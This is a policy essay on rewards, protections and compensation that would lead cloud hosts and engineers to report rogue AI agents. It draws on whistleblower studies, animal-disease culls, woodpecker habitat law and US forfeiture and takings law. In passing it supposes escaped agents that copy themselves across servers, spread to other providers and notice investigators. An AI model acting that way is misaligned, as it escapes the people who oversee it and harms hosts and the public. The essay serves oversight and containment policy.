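Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran a laboratory experiment with 471 participants. Some played three-person companies, in which a manager could increase the company's earnings by breaking the law, at the expense of other participants who played the public. Employees then said whether they would report this. Reporting cost an employee $2.50, and in half of the treatments it also earned a $5 reward. The reward made reporting significantly more likely and did little to crowd out other motives, according to a 2017 draft of the paper. The experiment suggests that even a small payment can work if it clearly exceeds the cost of reporting. But every report of a real offence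 in the laboratory succeeded, and a cloud engineer cannot be sure that a report will.

In some versions of the experiment, members of the public could send smiling or frowning faces to employees who reported. Knowing they could be judged made employees less likely to report when the public did not know that the offence had harmed them. Few people would notice the harm from a quiet rogue agent, so a reward scheme should probably keep the names of people who report secret.

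A more recent survey suggests that the sums need not be enormous. Iwasaki (2025), in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, asked 315 American adults to imagine working for a carmaker that was leaving out a device that reduces harmful emissions. Of those who would not report this to the authorities for free, 73 per cent said they would do so for $200,000. However, the respondents risked nothing by their answers and were paid 60 cents to fill in a short questionnaire.

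A reward of a few thousand dollars looks like a poor choice for employees, because it risks weakening moral motives and does little for someone who might lose a job. A government that cannot afford a substantial sum may do better to offer protection without payment. A large reward need not insult people who would have reported for free, because they can decline it, as one Deutsche Bank employee did with an SEC award.

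### Whether rewards deter wrongdoing

Rewards can also prevent offences, because people who fear that a colleague will report them may behave better. Nyreröd and Spagnolo describe a 2020 study by Leder-Luis of four large whistleblower suits over fraud against Medicare, the American health programme mainly for older people. Leder-Luis compared spending on the treatments in the suits with spending on a weighted combination of similar treatments. The suits saved more than $18 billion over their first five years, and the savings averaged 6.7 times what the defendants paid to settle. By comparison, the government spent about $108.5 million on all such whistleblower suits in 2018. But Leder-Luis chose large, successful suits, so a typical one probably deters much less.

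Other studies find deterrence in corporate finance. Dey and colleagues cite Berger and Lee (2019) as part of the evidence that whistleblowing deters false accounting and aggressive tax avoidance. Nyreröd and Spagnolo also describe a study of insider trading, in which company insiders profit from information the public doesn't have. After the SEC's reward scheme began, insiders' share purchases became less profitable at companies that had lobbied against the scheme, relative to those at other companies.

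This evidence applies only partly to AI agents. An agent that strays while pursuing a task has probably not considered whether anyone would be paid to report it. Rewards could deter an operator from leaving an agent unattended or a host from hiding one, but only if the law punishes them for it. American law usually doesn't punish a host for staying silent.

### Whether an engineer should tell a manager first

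Businesses often object that government rewards would persuade staff to bypass their managers. Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, models this choice and finds that increasing the reward first encourages internal reporting and then discourages it.

In the model, an employee learns that a company is about to commit an offence and can warn its compliance department, which will make the offence less profitable. The company then decides whether to go ahead. If it does, the employee can report it to the authorities and claim a reward. The employee gives the internal warning when

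c ≤ (P₀ − P₁)(H − W)

c is what the employee personally loses by giving the warning. P₀ is the chance that the company breaks the law without the warning, and P₁ is the chance that it does so with the warning. H is what the employee would give up to prevent the harm, and W is the average net gain from reporting to the authorities.

Without a reward, the employee is unlikely to go to the authorities, so the company can ignore the warning. P₀ and P₁ are then equal, and the warning is pointless. A moderate reward makes an outside report a credible threat, so the company takes the warning more seriously. If the reward is so large that W exceeds H, the employee gains more from letting the offence happen than from preventing it. In Iwasaki's numerical example, internal reporting is most likely when the expected reward is 10 units and stops entirely at 18.5. Society does best at 13 units, because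 the extra outside reports outweigh the lost warnings.

Suppose a cloud engineer would give up $40,000 to see a rogue agent stopped, and reporting it to the authorities would cost the engineer $30,000. With a $110,000 reward and a 50 per cent chance of confirmation, the expected gain from reporting (W) is $25,000. This is less than $40,000, so the engineer may tell a manager. With a $610,000 reward, W is $275,000. The engineer would then keep quiet until the evidence was strong enough to claim the reward, and the agent might copy itself in the meantime.

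Actual whistleblowers usually tell their employers first. According to Iwasaki's summary, *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, about 90 per cent of employees who filed False Claims Act suits between 2007 and 2010 had first reported the problem internally. This figure leaves out everyone who didn't sue because their employer fixed the problem, and it doesn't show what people would have done without rewards. Dey and colleagues provide a better test. They found that the share of whistleblowers who had first told their employers did not fall when the court rulings made suits more lucrative. In Iwasaki's 2025 survey, 61 per cent of people who valued others' welfare highly and 45 per cent of more self-interested people said that they would always tell the company first, whatever the reward, but many others might not.

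Telling a manager is less useful at a hosting company than in Iwasaki's model, which assumes an honest compliance department. The host may evict the agent and tell nobody, or do nothing. Among the whistleblowers in Dey and colleagues' study who had told their employers first, 60 per cent said the company had ignored them and only 6 per cent said it had investigated. These cases all ended in lawsuits, so they are probably worse than average.

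A law could remove the conflict by letting engineers keep their claim to a reward when they tell a manager and the company then reports the agent. An engineer could file a dated note with the authorities to prove who noticed the agent first. The company and the engineer could split a single reward, so the government wouldn't pay twice.

Very large rewards may also lead managers to withhold information from their staff. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a recent model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker who could fix it. If the reward for reporting the defect outside the company is too high, the manager doesn't tell the worker, and both repairs and reports become rarer. A neocloud worried about such reports could likewise restrict access to its traffic logs, which would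 leave its engineers with little to report and make intruders harder to catch. *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) models a related danger, that employers will avoid hiring productive workers who might report them. Both results are theoretical, and neither establishes how large a reward would have to be to cause these harms.

### Companies respond to rewards differently from employees

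The studies of moral motives are about individuals, so their findings do not apply directly to companies. A company has no moral motives of its own for a payment to weaken, although the managers who decide for it do. A company also does not have to choose, as an engineer does, between telling a manager and telling the government. The False Claims Act studies are mostly about employees, with some customers, contractors and competitors, and the deterrence studies show how companies behave when other people might report them. None of this evidence shows how large a reward a company would want for reporting its own customer.

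Research on cartels comes closer, because it covers companies that report other companies. In a 2004 model by Spagnolo, a reward funded by the others' fines for the first cartel member to confess makes members distrust one another and can stop cartels from forming. Nyreröd and Spagnolo also cite a 2012 experiment by Bigoni and colleagues in which such rewards strongly deterred cartels. A host and its tenant are not a cartel, but an agent may get its computing power through several businesses. If only the first to report could collect a reward, a reseller would have to worry that the data-centre owner or the software platform would report first.

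### Fixed sums, shares and payments that change over time

Employees and companies also need different forms of payment. A fixed sum suits employees, because losing a job costs an engineer the same whether the tenant rented one chip or 512. It suits companies less well, because a company's loss depends on how much the tenant rents.

The table compares four kinds of reward for a host that reports 30 days after it becomes suspicious. As in the earlier example, investigators confirm half of all reports, and the government pays for any seized machines. The host needs two weeks to find a new tenant. The reward rates are invented.

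| | One cheap server, agent's wallet empty | 512 chips, $500,000 in the agent's wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Reward that the host needs | $40,000 | $934,000 |
| Fixed sum | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| 30 per cent of the agent's assets | Nothing | $150,000 |
| $40,000 plus twice the rent lost | About $40,000 | $984,000 |
| $110,000, falling by $1,100 a day | $77,000 | $77,000 |

The fixed sum is more than the host needs to report the small agent, but only about an eighth of what it needs to report the large one. Nyreröd and Spagnolo make a similar criticism of fixed, low rewards, which they say attract people with poor information and little to lose, but not those who know most about serious offences. They prefer a percentage of the money recovered, because it grows with the offence. That works less well for rogue agents, because a dangerous one may have no money to recover.

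Paying by severity matches the host's needs best. The payment can use lost rent, which the company's accounts can document, as a rough measure of how much computing the agent used. But an agent on one cheap server might lead investigators to a hundred others, so the payment should also reflect how many copies they find because of the report.

Paying more for more severe cases can encourage witnesses to delay reporting. Suppose an agent doubles its number of copies every week and the reward doubles with it. A witness then gains on average by waiting a week if the chance that someone else will report first is below 50 per cent. The government could avoid this by basing the reward on the number of copies when the witness first became suspicious, if records show when that was.

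A reward that falls over time also discourages hosts from delaying a report. The eight-chip tenant pays about $526 a day, so if investigators confirm half of all reports, the reward must fall by at least $1,052 a day to cancel the gain from another day's rent. For the 512-chip tenant, it would have to fall by about $67,400 a day, and a $110,000 reward would reach zero within two days. An initial grace period would give the host time to check its suspicion before the reward began to fall.

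The government should pay quickly too. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $140,000 paid in four years is worth about $96,000 today. False Claims Act whistleblowers wait for a legal case to end, but someone who reports a rogue agent could receive the money as soon as technical staff confirmed that the agent was rogue.

### Paying hosts to keep looking

All these rewards pay for a report, but somebody has to notice the agent first, and monitoring costs money even in years when no agent appears. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this problem in a model of private regulators that check AI companies. A regulator can spend 1 unit on good tools, which catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, or spend nothing and catch none. The companies know which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to cut corners.

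Bova and colleagues compare a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company caught with a *vigilant incentive*, a standing fee of 1.2 units that the regulator loses if it misses an unsafe company. The table shows what a regulator earns when AI companies behave safely only under careful supervision.

| | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Standing fee | 0.2 | 0 |

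A careful regulator paid by bounty deters every offender, so it catches nobody and loses the money it spent on tools. It does better by giving up, and the companies then become unsafe again. With a standing fee, the regulator earns money because nothing goes wrong. Bounties could cause the same problem in hosting if rogue agents can tell which hosts monitor their tenants and avoid them.

Even if rogue agents choose hosts at random, a bounty pays for little monitoring when such agents are rare. Suppose that good monitoring costs a host $100,000 a year and catches 60 per cent of rogue agents, and that the host has a 1 per cent chance of receiving one in any year. The host can expect to catch one about every 167 years. The bounty would have to be about $16.7 million to cover the cost of monitoring, and a bounty that large would be a strong temptation to stage a fake incident.

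A standing fee doesn't solve this problem by itself. If agents arrive at random, a careless host would lose its fee in at most 1 per cent of years and a careful one in 0.4 per cent. The difference is so small that the fee, too, would have to be $16.7 million to make monitoring worthwhile. Bova and colleagues' result depends on careless supervision attracting bad behaviour and on a government that can detect the regulators' failures.

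Because real agents are rare, the government could plant harmless ones. If it secretly rented a server for a test agent at every host once a year, a careless host would always fail the test and lose its fee, while a careful one would pass 60 per cent of the time. A fee of about $167,000 would then cover the cost of monitoring. At an average payment of $100,000 per host, paying the 209 chip-rental companies that SemiAnalysis tracked in 2025 would cost about $21 million a year, plus the cost of the tests. A bounty of $167,000 for each planted agent a host caught would have the same effect.

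The tests would have to resemble real rogue agents, but nobody has yet confirmed a case of a fully escaped agent to model them on. They would also have to allow for how much each business can see. A company that rents out whole machines and cannot look inside them might fail however carefully it watched, and would soon stop paying for monitoring that never earned the fee.

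## Whether seizure without compensation stops people reporting

Some people would compensate hosts for any losses from reporting, but would neither reward nor fine them. They argue that a host with a rogue agent on its machines has usually done nothing wrong, and that everyone benefits from its report, so it should not have to bear the cost. A host that lost nothing by reporting would also have little reason to keep quiet, because even a small chance of discovery would make staying silent worse than reporting.

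### What a provider could lose

A host that calls the police could lose much more than the tenant's business. Investigators may take its servers as evidence, or leave them in place and forbid the host to erase them. A court may order the host to hand over prepaid fees or cryptocurrency that came from a crime. If the tenant shares a rack with other customers, their services may go offline and they may demand refunds.

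In June 2011, FBI agents investigating one customer of the hosting company DigitalOne took three racks of equipment from a data centre in Virginia. The racks also served dozens of other customers, and several unrelated websites went down.

Carpathia Hosting rented more than 1,000 servers to the file-sharing site Megaupload, which American prosecutors shut down in January 2012. Investigators copied some of the data and left the servers behind, but Carpathia could not safely erase them and rent them out again because the defendants and others wanted the data preserved. Carpathia told the court that keeping the servers cost $9,000 a day, or about $3.3 million a year.

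Neither company had reported its customer, but a host that did report could suffer in the same way. A scheme that paid only for confiscated hardware would have given Carpathia nothing, because it kept its servers but could not use them.

### How sheep farmers responded to higher payments

The best data on compensation and reporting come from sheep farming. Scrapie is a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, and from 1952 to 1992 the US government bought infected animals to try to eradicate it. An infected sheep can look healthy for a long time. A farmer who suspected scrapie could report it and be paid, or say nothing and send the animal to slaughter. Kuchler and Hamm (2000), in *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs*, compared the number of confirmed cases each year with the ratio of the maximum payment to the market price of lambs.

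When this relative payment rose by 1 per cent, confirmed cases rose by 1.75 per cent in the short run and by about 3.4 per cent over nearly two years. The short-run response was slightly weaker, at 1.55 per cent, in periods when the government also destroyed the rest of the farmer's flock. In the late 1970s the maximum payment for a registered sheep rose from $90 to $300, and cases climbed for more than a decade afterwards. Farmers knew that 1993 would be their last chance to collect, and there were more than twice as many cases that year as in the year before or the year after, which suggests that many farmers had been able to find infected sheep all along.

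The study shows that farmers respond strongly to the size of a payment, but it compares years rather than individual farms, so other changes could explain part of the pattern. Farmers received some payment in every year it covers, so it can't show how many would have reported without one. The payment was also partly a reward, because a sheep with scrapie is worth little once people know it is sick.

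Kuchler and Hamm also explain that if reports fall while payments hold steady or rise, the disease is probably becoming rarer, but if payments fall as well, farmers may have stopped looking for it. A government that cut compensation for hosts and then received fewer reports could not tell from that whether there were fewer rogue agents.

### Farmers who sell sick birds

A poultry farmer whose birds start dying of bird flu can often sell the rest quickly. In *The Perceived Value of Passive Animal Health Surveillance*, an interview study in Vietnam, 17 chicken farmers in one area said they could sell larger sick birds for 33 to 83 per cent of the market price. In another area, farmers could sell sick and dead birds to python and crocodile farms for 10 to 20 per cent. If a government offered half the market price, payable months later, farmers in the first area would still sell many of their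 birds to traders.

*Poultry farmer response to disease outbreaks in smallholder farming systems* followed 53 small farms in southern Vietnam. In flocks of up to 16 birds raised for meat, the estimated probability that the farmer would sell or slaughter the birds was 56 per cent higher during an outbreak, and 214 per cent higher if birds had died suddenly. Selling the birds can spread the virus to markets and other farms. A host that evicts a rogue agent likewise gets rid of its own problem by passing it to someone else.

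Elsewhere, few people report. In *Knowledge, attitudes and practices related to avian influenza among poultry workers*, a survey in Nepal, only 4 per cent of respondents said they had notified the authorities about sick or dead birds. Among the Indonesian traders surveyed in *Knowledge and Perceptions of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI) among Poultry Traders*, 74 per cent of those in Bali would not report suspicious deaths. Neither survey shows how much of this failure to report is about money. *Role of regulatory capacity in the animal and human health systems* quotes a Cambodian owner who never reported, even when many chickens died, because the deaths seemed a normal part of the season. Compensation would not have led that owner to report, just as it would not lead a cloud provider to report a customer whose activity looks normal to it.

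Pig farmers in Vietnam have several reasons to hide African swine fever, according to *A stochastic simulation model of African swine fever transmission*. A small farmer can lose the whole herd over one confirmed case. Compensation is low and can take several months to several years to arrive. Farmers also worry about their reputation, and they can tell themselves that the pigs have some other disease. A neocloud that had borrowed to buy its chips would be in a similar position, and might go bankrupt waiting for compensation, even if the promised amount was generous.

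*Partitioning, a Novel Approach to Mitigate the Risk and Impact* adds that pig farmers gain no advantage by reporting early. Officials stop all movement of animals until the laboratory result arrives, and if the test is positive, the farmer loses the herd whether the report came early or late. The paper describes under-reporting as common where compensation is insufficient.

Farmers in Israel reported bird flu quickly and cooperated with the cull, and *Multifocal Avian Influenza (H5N1) Outbreak* credits this to prompt compensation at the full market price. That judgement rests on a single outbreak, with no comparison group of farmers who received less. Most research on bird flu and swine fever has the same weakness. Like the scrapie figures, it links poor compensation with concealment, but it doesn't measure how much one causes the other.

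### Landowners who cut their trees early

The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage the habitat of a protected animal, and it doesn't compensate them for the timber they may no longer cut. In the 1980s, a single colony of red-cockaded woodpeckers could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000. The birds nest in old pines, which the owner can legally cut down before the birds arrive.

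Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990 to see whether owners cut trees early to keep woodpeckers from settling. After accounting for the age, type and value of the timber, the predicted chance that an owner would cut a stand of 50-year-old pines was 44.1 per cent with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles and 50.9 per cent with 171. Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees about 3.3 years younger on average, which could mean that most changed nothing while a few cut decades early.

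Other research is mixed. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut. Michael's earlier *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998) found the effect only among industrial landowners. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. Officials became less strict during that decade. In 1992 they drafted guidelines that roughly halved the area an owner had to protect for each colony, and in 1995 they started the Safe Harbor programme.

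News From The States reports that under the Safe Harbor agreements, surveyors count the woodpeckers already on the land and the owner promises to maintain at least that number. If more birds arrive, the owner may remove their nesting trees after giving 60 days' notice, so attracting woodpeckers no longer exposes the owner to unlimited losses. The decline in early cutting fits this change, but doesn't prove that the programme caused it.

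A host can also evict an odd customer before the law applies, while the host's suspicion is still too weak to report. Compensation for seized machines would discourage this only if the host could count on it in advance. A government could offer hosts an agreement like Safe Harbor, in which the host keeps certain payment and traffic records and the government promises that nothing found in them will cost the host more than a fixed sum.

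### Buried treasure and forged banknotes

Under the Treasure Act 1996, anyone who finds treasure in England, Wales or Northern Ireland must report it within 14 days. A museum that wants the find pays its market value, which the finder and the landowner usually share. The Act took effect on 24 September 1997. The number of cases rose from 79 in 1997 to 1,267 in 2017, according to Clarke's *The Treasure Act 1996* (2021), an article on a coin dealer's website. The government's *Reported Treasure Finds 2023 and 2024 Statistical Release* (2025) gives a provisional figure of 1,540 for 2024, the highest on record.

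These figures don't establish that paying finders increases reporting, because the old law of treasure trove already paid rewards. The Act widened the legal definition of treasure, as the tax authority's guidance *Found objects and treasure* explains, and in 1997 the government also began a scheme to record finds made by the public. Metal detecting has become more popular too, and detectorists made 95 per cent of the finds in 2023. The English record shows that finders will report in large numbers when they expect fair treatment, but not how many would stop reporting if the payments ended.

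Austria tried the opposite approach. *Archaeological Responses to 5 Decades of Metal Detecting in Austria* (Karl, 2016) describes a 1999 law that let the state confiscate the finder's share of anything dug up without a permit, and limited permits to archaeology graduates. The heritage agency then received fewer reports. It believed that illegal detecting was also declining, but detectorists estimated that their number had doubled every decade, from about 250 in the 1970s to about 2,000 by 2010. By Karl's figures, Austria had about twice as many online detecting forum members per head as Britain.

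Confiscation is only one possible reason for the drop in reports. After 1999, amateurs who reported a find from a search were also confessing to an offence, which might have kept them quiet even if the state had paid them. Researchers also disagree about whether strict laws reduce metal detecting. Samuel Hardy's 2017 comparison of 12 countries favoured restrictive laws, but Karl argues in his reply, *Estimating numbers*, that Hardy's method is seriously flawed.

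Forged banknotes are a clear case of seizure without compensation. A person who hands in a suspect note to a British bank gets a form, and a refund only if the note turns out to be genuine, according to UK Finance's *Counterfeit notes*. Someone who spends a forged note instead gets its full value but commits a crime, according to the Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes*. The number of people who do this is hard to measure, because they would have to admit to a crime in a survey. Currency News describes forgeries passing from hand to hand in cash markets far from any bank, but gives no figures.

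### Which comparison is closest to hosting

Livestock disease is the closest comparison. The farmer owns the animals lawfully, usually notices the problem before any official does, and can profit by passing it on to others. The disease also spreads, so late reporting hurts people beyond the farm. One difference is that a laboratory can confirm bird flu within days, while no test can confirm that an agent has no owner.

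The woodpecker study is the second-best comparison. It is good evidence that businesses act early to avoid an uncompensated loss, though the landowners had nothing to report when they cut their trees. Treasure is a weaker comparison because the finder gains a windfall, whereas a host stands to lose equipment it has already paid for. Forged banknotes are the weakest comparison because the holder loses a small sum once, with no continuing income at stake, and nobody has good data on what holders do.

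All four comparisons leave out that a server, unlike a culled animal, can be used again. Investigators can copy its memory and disks, and the host can then erase the machine and rent it out. Fraser cites an audit which found that British farmers received over £1.1 billion for animals slaughtered during the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak. Hosts should need far less compensation. If investigators returned the eight-chip server from the earlier example after three days, the host would lose about $1,600 in rent instead of $250,000 in property.

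Copying will not always be enough. A server loses the contents of its working memory when the power is cut, so investigators have to copy them while the agent is still running, and the agent might notice. A trusted execution environment may prevent investigators from reading the memory at all. An intruder may also have altered the firmware, the basic software built into the hardware, and wiping the disks would not fix that. A copy of a shared server would include other customers' files, which the investigators may have no right to see.

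Even a host that is fully compensated for seized machines loses the tenant's rent and bears the costs of reporting. Similarly, compensation schemes for farmers usually pay for the animals but not for the months in which the farm has nothing to sell.

### Whether full compensation makes hosts careless

Critics object that a host compensated for its losses has less reason to keep rogue agents out. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the tendency to take fewer precautions when someone else pays for the damage. Tonsor and Schulz (2018) quote the economists Wang and Hennessy's view that governments generally do better to subsidise prevention than to subsidise the destruction of infected animals.

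Kuchler and Hamm describe an extreme form, in which farmers produce sick animals for the money. In their model, the number of sheep susceptible to a disease changes from year to year as follows:

Sₜ = (1 + g − f)Sₜ₋₁ + f(Sₜ₋₁)²/Q

Q is the size of the breeding stock, S is the number of susceptible sheep in it, g is the rate at which they multiply, and f is the share of them that farmers find and replace each year. The last term accounts for replacements that are also susceptible. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sheep are susceptible, farmers find and replace half of these each year, and g is zero. The number of susceptible sheep falls to 55 in a year. If farmers also breed susceptible sheep for the payment, so that g is 60 per cent, it rises to 115.

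Sheep farmers could hardly infect their own flocks with scrapie to collect compensation, since even scientists didn't understand how it spread. But a host could easily start an agent or knowingly accept one. It would gain nothing from this if compensation never exceeded the machines' current value. If the government paid the original price of ageing chips, however, a seizure would become a profitable way to replace them.

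Ordinary carelessness is harder to prevent. Suppose better security costs a host $6,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a seizure from 5 to 1 per cent. If the host has $250,000 of property at risk and would get no compensation, the security saves it $10,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. Full compensation would remove that saving. The host will pay for the security only if compensation covers no more than 40 per cent of the loss, but a host that found an agent would then lose at least $150,000 by reporting it.

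Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2009) study this conflict in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard Is Followed by Adverse Selection*. A government cannot see which precautions a farmer took before an outbreak or whether the herd is infected afterwards. They ask how payments can encourage both precautions and reporting, and find a trade-off between sharing the farmer's risk and using resources efficiently. The practical lesson, according to teaching slides from Michigan State University, is that one payment cannot achieve two goals, so the government needs a second tool, and that farmers must bear some of the loss.

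One solution is to pay careful owners more. Since 2016, American poultry farmers have had to meet disease-prevention conditions to qualify for bird flu payments. *The Complexities of African Swine Fever Diagnosis and Control* proposes a sliding scale for pig farmers in Ghana. Three assessors would score each farm's precautions. A farm scoring above 80 per cent would recover 70 per cent of the cost of its culled animals, while one scoring 50 to 59 per cent would recover 40 to 49 per cent.

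In the hosting example, the government could pay in full if the host had the better security and pay half if it didn't. A careless host that always reported would then lose $6,250 a year on average, slightly more than the security costs. But once an agent is on its machines, it is too late for precautions and the careless host loses $125,000 by reporting, so the hosts most likely to have rogue agents would have the strongest reason to hide them.

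It would be better to charge hosts for carelessness whether or not an agent ever appears. Any host found without the better security at an annual inspection could pay $7,000 more in licence fees or insurance premiums. Buying the security would then be cheaper, and the government could still fully compensate every host that reports.

Paying less for late reports has fewer drawbacks, because a host that discovers an agent can still avoid the cut by reporting promptly. The British government pays for birds that are healthy when a bird flu cull begins, but not for those already sick or dead, so farmers lose money every day they wait to report. A scheme for hosts could pay for the machines that the agent occupied when the host first became suspicious, but not for those it spread to later. The cut should grow gradually, because a host that had already forfeited the whole payment would have no more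 reason to report than one offered no leniency.

### What American law gives an innocent owner

American law protects innocent owners fairly well from permanent confiscation (*forfeiture*), but poorly from losing property that investigators need as evidence.

In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a state could confiscate a car that a man had used to meet a prostitute, even though his wife owned half of it and didn't know what he had done. Congress responded in 2000 with the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act, which lets owners keep their property in most federal cases if they prove their innocence on the balance of probabilities. State laws on innocent owners vary.

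The Act already gives a host some reason to report. An owner who learns of a crime must do everything reasonable to stop it, and can show this by promptly telling the police and either cutting off the user or working with the police to prevent further misuse. A host that knew about a hacking agent could probably keep its servers if it reported the agent, but might lose them if it stayed silent. The Act also protects a business that accepts criminal money as payment for a service, but only if it had no reasonable cause to suspect where the money came from. A host could therefore keep the rent it received before it became suspicious but might have to give up what it received afterwards.

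These protections work slowly. The government has up to 60 days after a seizure to notify the owner, and another 90 days to go to court after the owner files a claim. During those 150 days, the eight-chip server would have earned about $79,000. An owner facing hardship can ask for the property back sooner, but not if the government needs it as evidence. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution doesn't entitle owners to a separate early hearing on whether the police may hold property until the forfeiture case. The government must pay the legal fees of an owner who substantially wins.

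If investigators take a server only as evidence, the host can ask a judge to return it, but judges usually let the government keep what it still needs. Federal law generally bars lawsuits over damage to property that police hold as evidence. The Justice Department may pay up to $50,000, a fifth of the loss in the example, for property that its agents damage or lose. The Stored Communications Act requires the government to reimburse providers for the reasonable cost of finding and copying most customer records it demands, but a provider that reports voluntarily has no right to this reimbursement.

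### Whether an ordered shutdown is a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts have mostly rejected claims like those a host might bring over a seized server or a shutdown order.

In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), investigators seized about $150,000 worth of medicines from a pharmacy suspected of a crime. The medicines belonged to an innocent supplier and expired while the government held them. A federal appeals court held that seizing evidence is an exercise of police power and not a taking for public use, so the supplier received nothing. In 2012 the same court rejected a claim from a businessman who lost his files when his laptop failed in the custody of customs agents.

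An order to switch off a rogue agent would be even less likely to count as a taking, because the host would keep its server and could rent it to someone else. When a regulation limits how owners use their property without taking it, courts usually weigh the financial loss, the owners' reasonable expectations and the purpose of the rule. They also give governments a lot of freedom to deal with dangers that spread. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to order healthy-looking cedar trees destroyed, without paying for them, because they carried a disease of apple trees. Most courts also rejected takings claims from businesses that governments closed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

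A host would have a stronger claim if officials kept its machines to study the agent. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the government must pay when it takes possession of ordinary goods, in that case part of a raisin crop. Officials might also order a host to keep the agent running without payment while they watched it. The host could then make an argument similar to that of landlords whom a federal appeals court allowed to sue in August 2024 over a pandemic order that had stopped them evicting tenants who didn't pay.

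No small company could rely on winning such a case, so Congress would have to create a right to compensation. It did this for farmers in the Animal Health Protection Act of 2002, which provides for payment at fair market value when the government orders livestock destroyed, but not for animals that the owner moved in violation of the disease rules. A law for hosts could similarly deny compensation to a host that knowingly passed a rogue agent to another provider. The law should also cover rent lost while investigators hold a machine and refunds to other customers, since these may cost the host more than the machine itself.

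## Whether employees report when they are protected but not paid

Compensation for seized servers doesn't help an engineer at a hosting company, who owns none of the machines but risks losing their job by reporting. The European Union forbids employers to punish people who report breaches of many EU laws, but it doesn't pay those people. The United States also forbids retaliation in many fields, and it pays the awards described earlier for reports of fraud, tax evasion and securities offences.

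*The Inside Track* (Lockhart, 2024) reviews the dispute over rewards, drawing on 39 interviews in four countries. Britain's two main financial regulators opposed rewards in 2014 because they feared that payment would attract poor information, tempt traders to entrap one another, undermine companies' own reporting channels and benefit only a few people. The European Commission adopted its whistleblower proposals in 2018 without considering payment. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended rewards in 2017, but the idea stalled. Britain has since moved some way towards the American position, and in November 2025 its tax authority began offering informants 15 to 30 per cent of the extra tax it collects in large cases.

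Supporters of payment reply that protection often fails. In 2016 a Luxembourg court gave a suspended prison sentence to Antoine Deltour, an auditor who exposed the country's tax deals with multinationals, and the conviction stood until 2018. FREE Policy Briefs describes a British chief executive who tried to unmask a whistleblower. Regulators fined the executive £642,000, a small fraction of that year's pay. Both cases predate the EU's current rules, but they help explain why an employee might not trust a promise of protection.

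### What happens to people who report

A 2010 study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds that the companies' own governance had not uncovered, more than any other group. The press and industry regulators exposed 13 per cent each, and auditors about 10 per cent. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 per cent lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. That figure covers only 17 people, as Dey and colleagues point out, and all of them had exposed major frauds.

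The study's results for auditors are relevant to hosts because an auditor that exposes a fraud is also a business reporting a paying client. Half of these auditors lost the client within about a year, compared with about 14 per cent of auditors when someone else exposed the fraud.

Dey and colleagues studied a much larger sample of employees, all of whom had sued under the False Claims Act. More than a third said the company had fired them, 16 per cent described harassment, 10 per cent threats and 6 per cent demotion. Only 21 per cent reported no retaliation. These figures come from the employees' own claims in their lawsuits, and people who suffered retaliation may be more likely to sue.

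Their later careers were less bleak. Dey and colleagues found online profiles for 89 of the whistleblowers, who took about a year on average to find new work. For 52 per cent, the next job was at least as good as the old one, and for 10 per cent it was worse. Another 21 per cent became self-employed. About eight years after the lawsuit, 42 per cent were working in a different industry. People whose careers never recovered may be less likely to keep a profile, so outcomes for the whole group were probably somewhat worse.

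Ordinary workplace reports carry less risk. In a 2011 American survey described by the CFA Institute, 22 per cent of people who had reported misconduct said they had faced retaliation, but 46 per cent of those who had seen misconduct and stayed silent gave fear of retaliation as a reason. An engineer who reports a tenant probably faces a risk between these extremes, since the report accuses a customer but may also embarrass a manager.

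### The employee's calculation

An employee who cares only about money will report when

aA ≥ ℓY

An award covers an employee's expected loss from reporting if the award multiplied by the chance of receiving it is at least the income at risk multiplied by the chance of losing it. Suppose an engineer has $400,000 at risk, a 40 per cent chance of losing it by reporting and a 10 per cent chance of receiving an award. The expected loss is $160,000, so the award must be at least $1.6 million. If protection cuts the chance of losing the income to 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to $40,000 and an award of $400,000 is enough.

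A scheme that paid for half of all reports would have to offer this engineer $320,000 without protection or $80,000 with it. The $110,000 that was enough for a fully compensated host in the earlier example would therefore be enough for the engineer only with protection.

With no award, protection works only on people who would give up some money to see the agent stopped. Suppose the amounts engineers would give up are spread evenly between zero and $100,000. None of them will report if reporting costs them an average of $160,000, but 60 per cent will if it costs them $40,000.

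It is doubtful whether a law could reduce the risk that far. A ban on retaliation doesn't physically prevent a manager from dismissing anyone. It gives the employee a legal claim afterwards. If the claim succeeds with probability s and then makes good the whole loss, the average cost of reporting is

ℓY(1 − s)

The engineer's cost falls from $160,000 to $40,000 only if s is 75 per cent. The law professor Richard Moberly found that employees won only 3.6 per cent of the cases that officials decided in the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects staff of listed companies who report fraud. At that rate, the average cost falls only to about $154,000. This understates the law's protection, because many disputes end in settlements and some employers avoid retaliating for fear of being sued. Moberly's figures are also about 20 years old.

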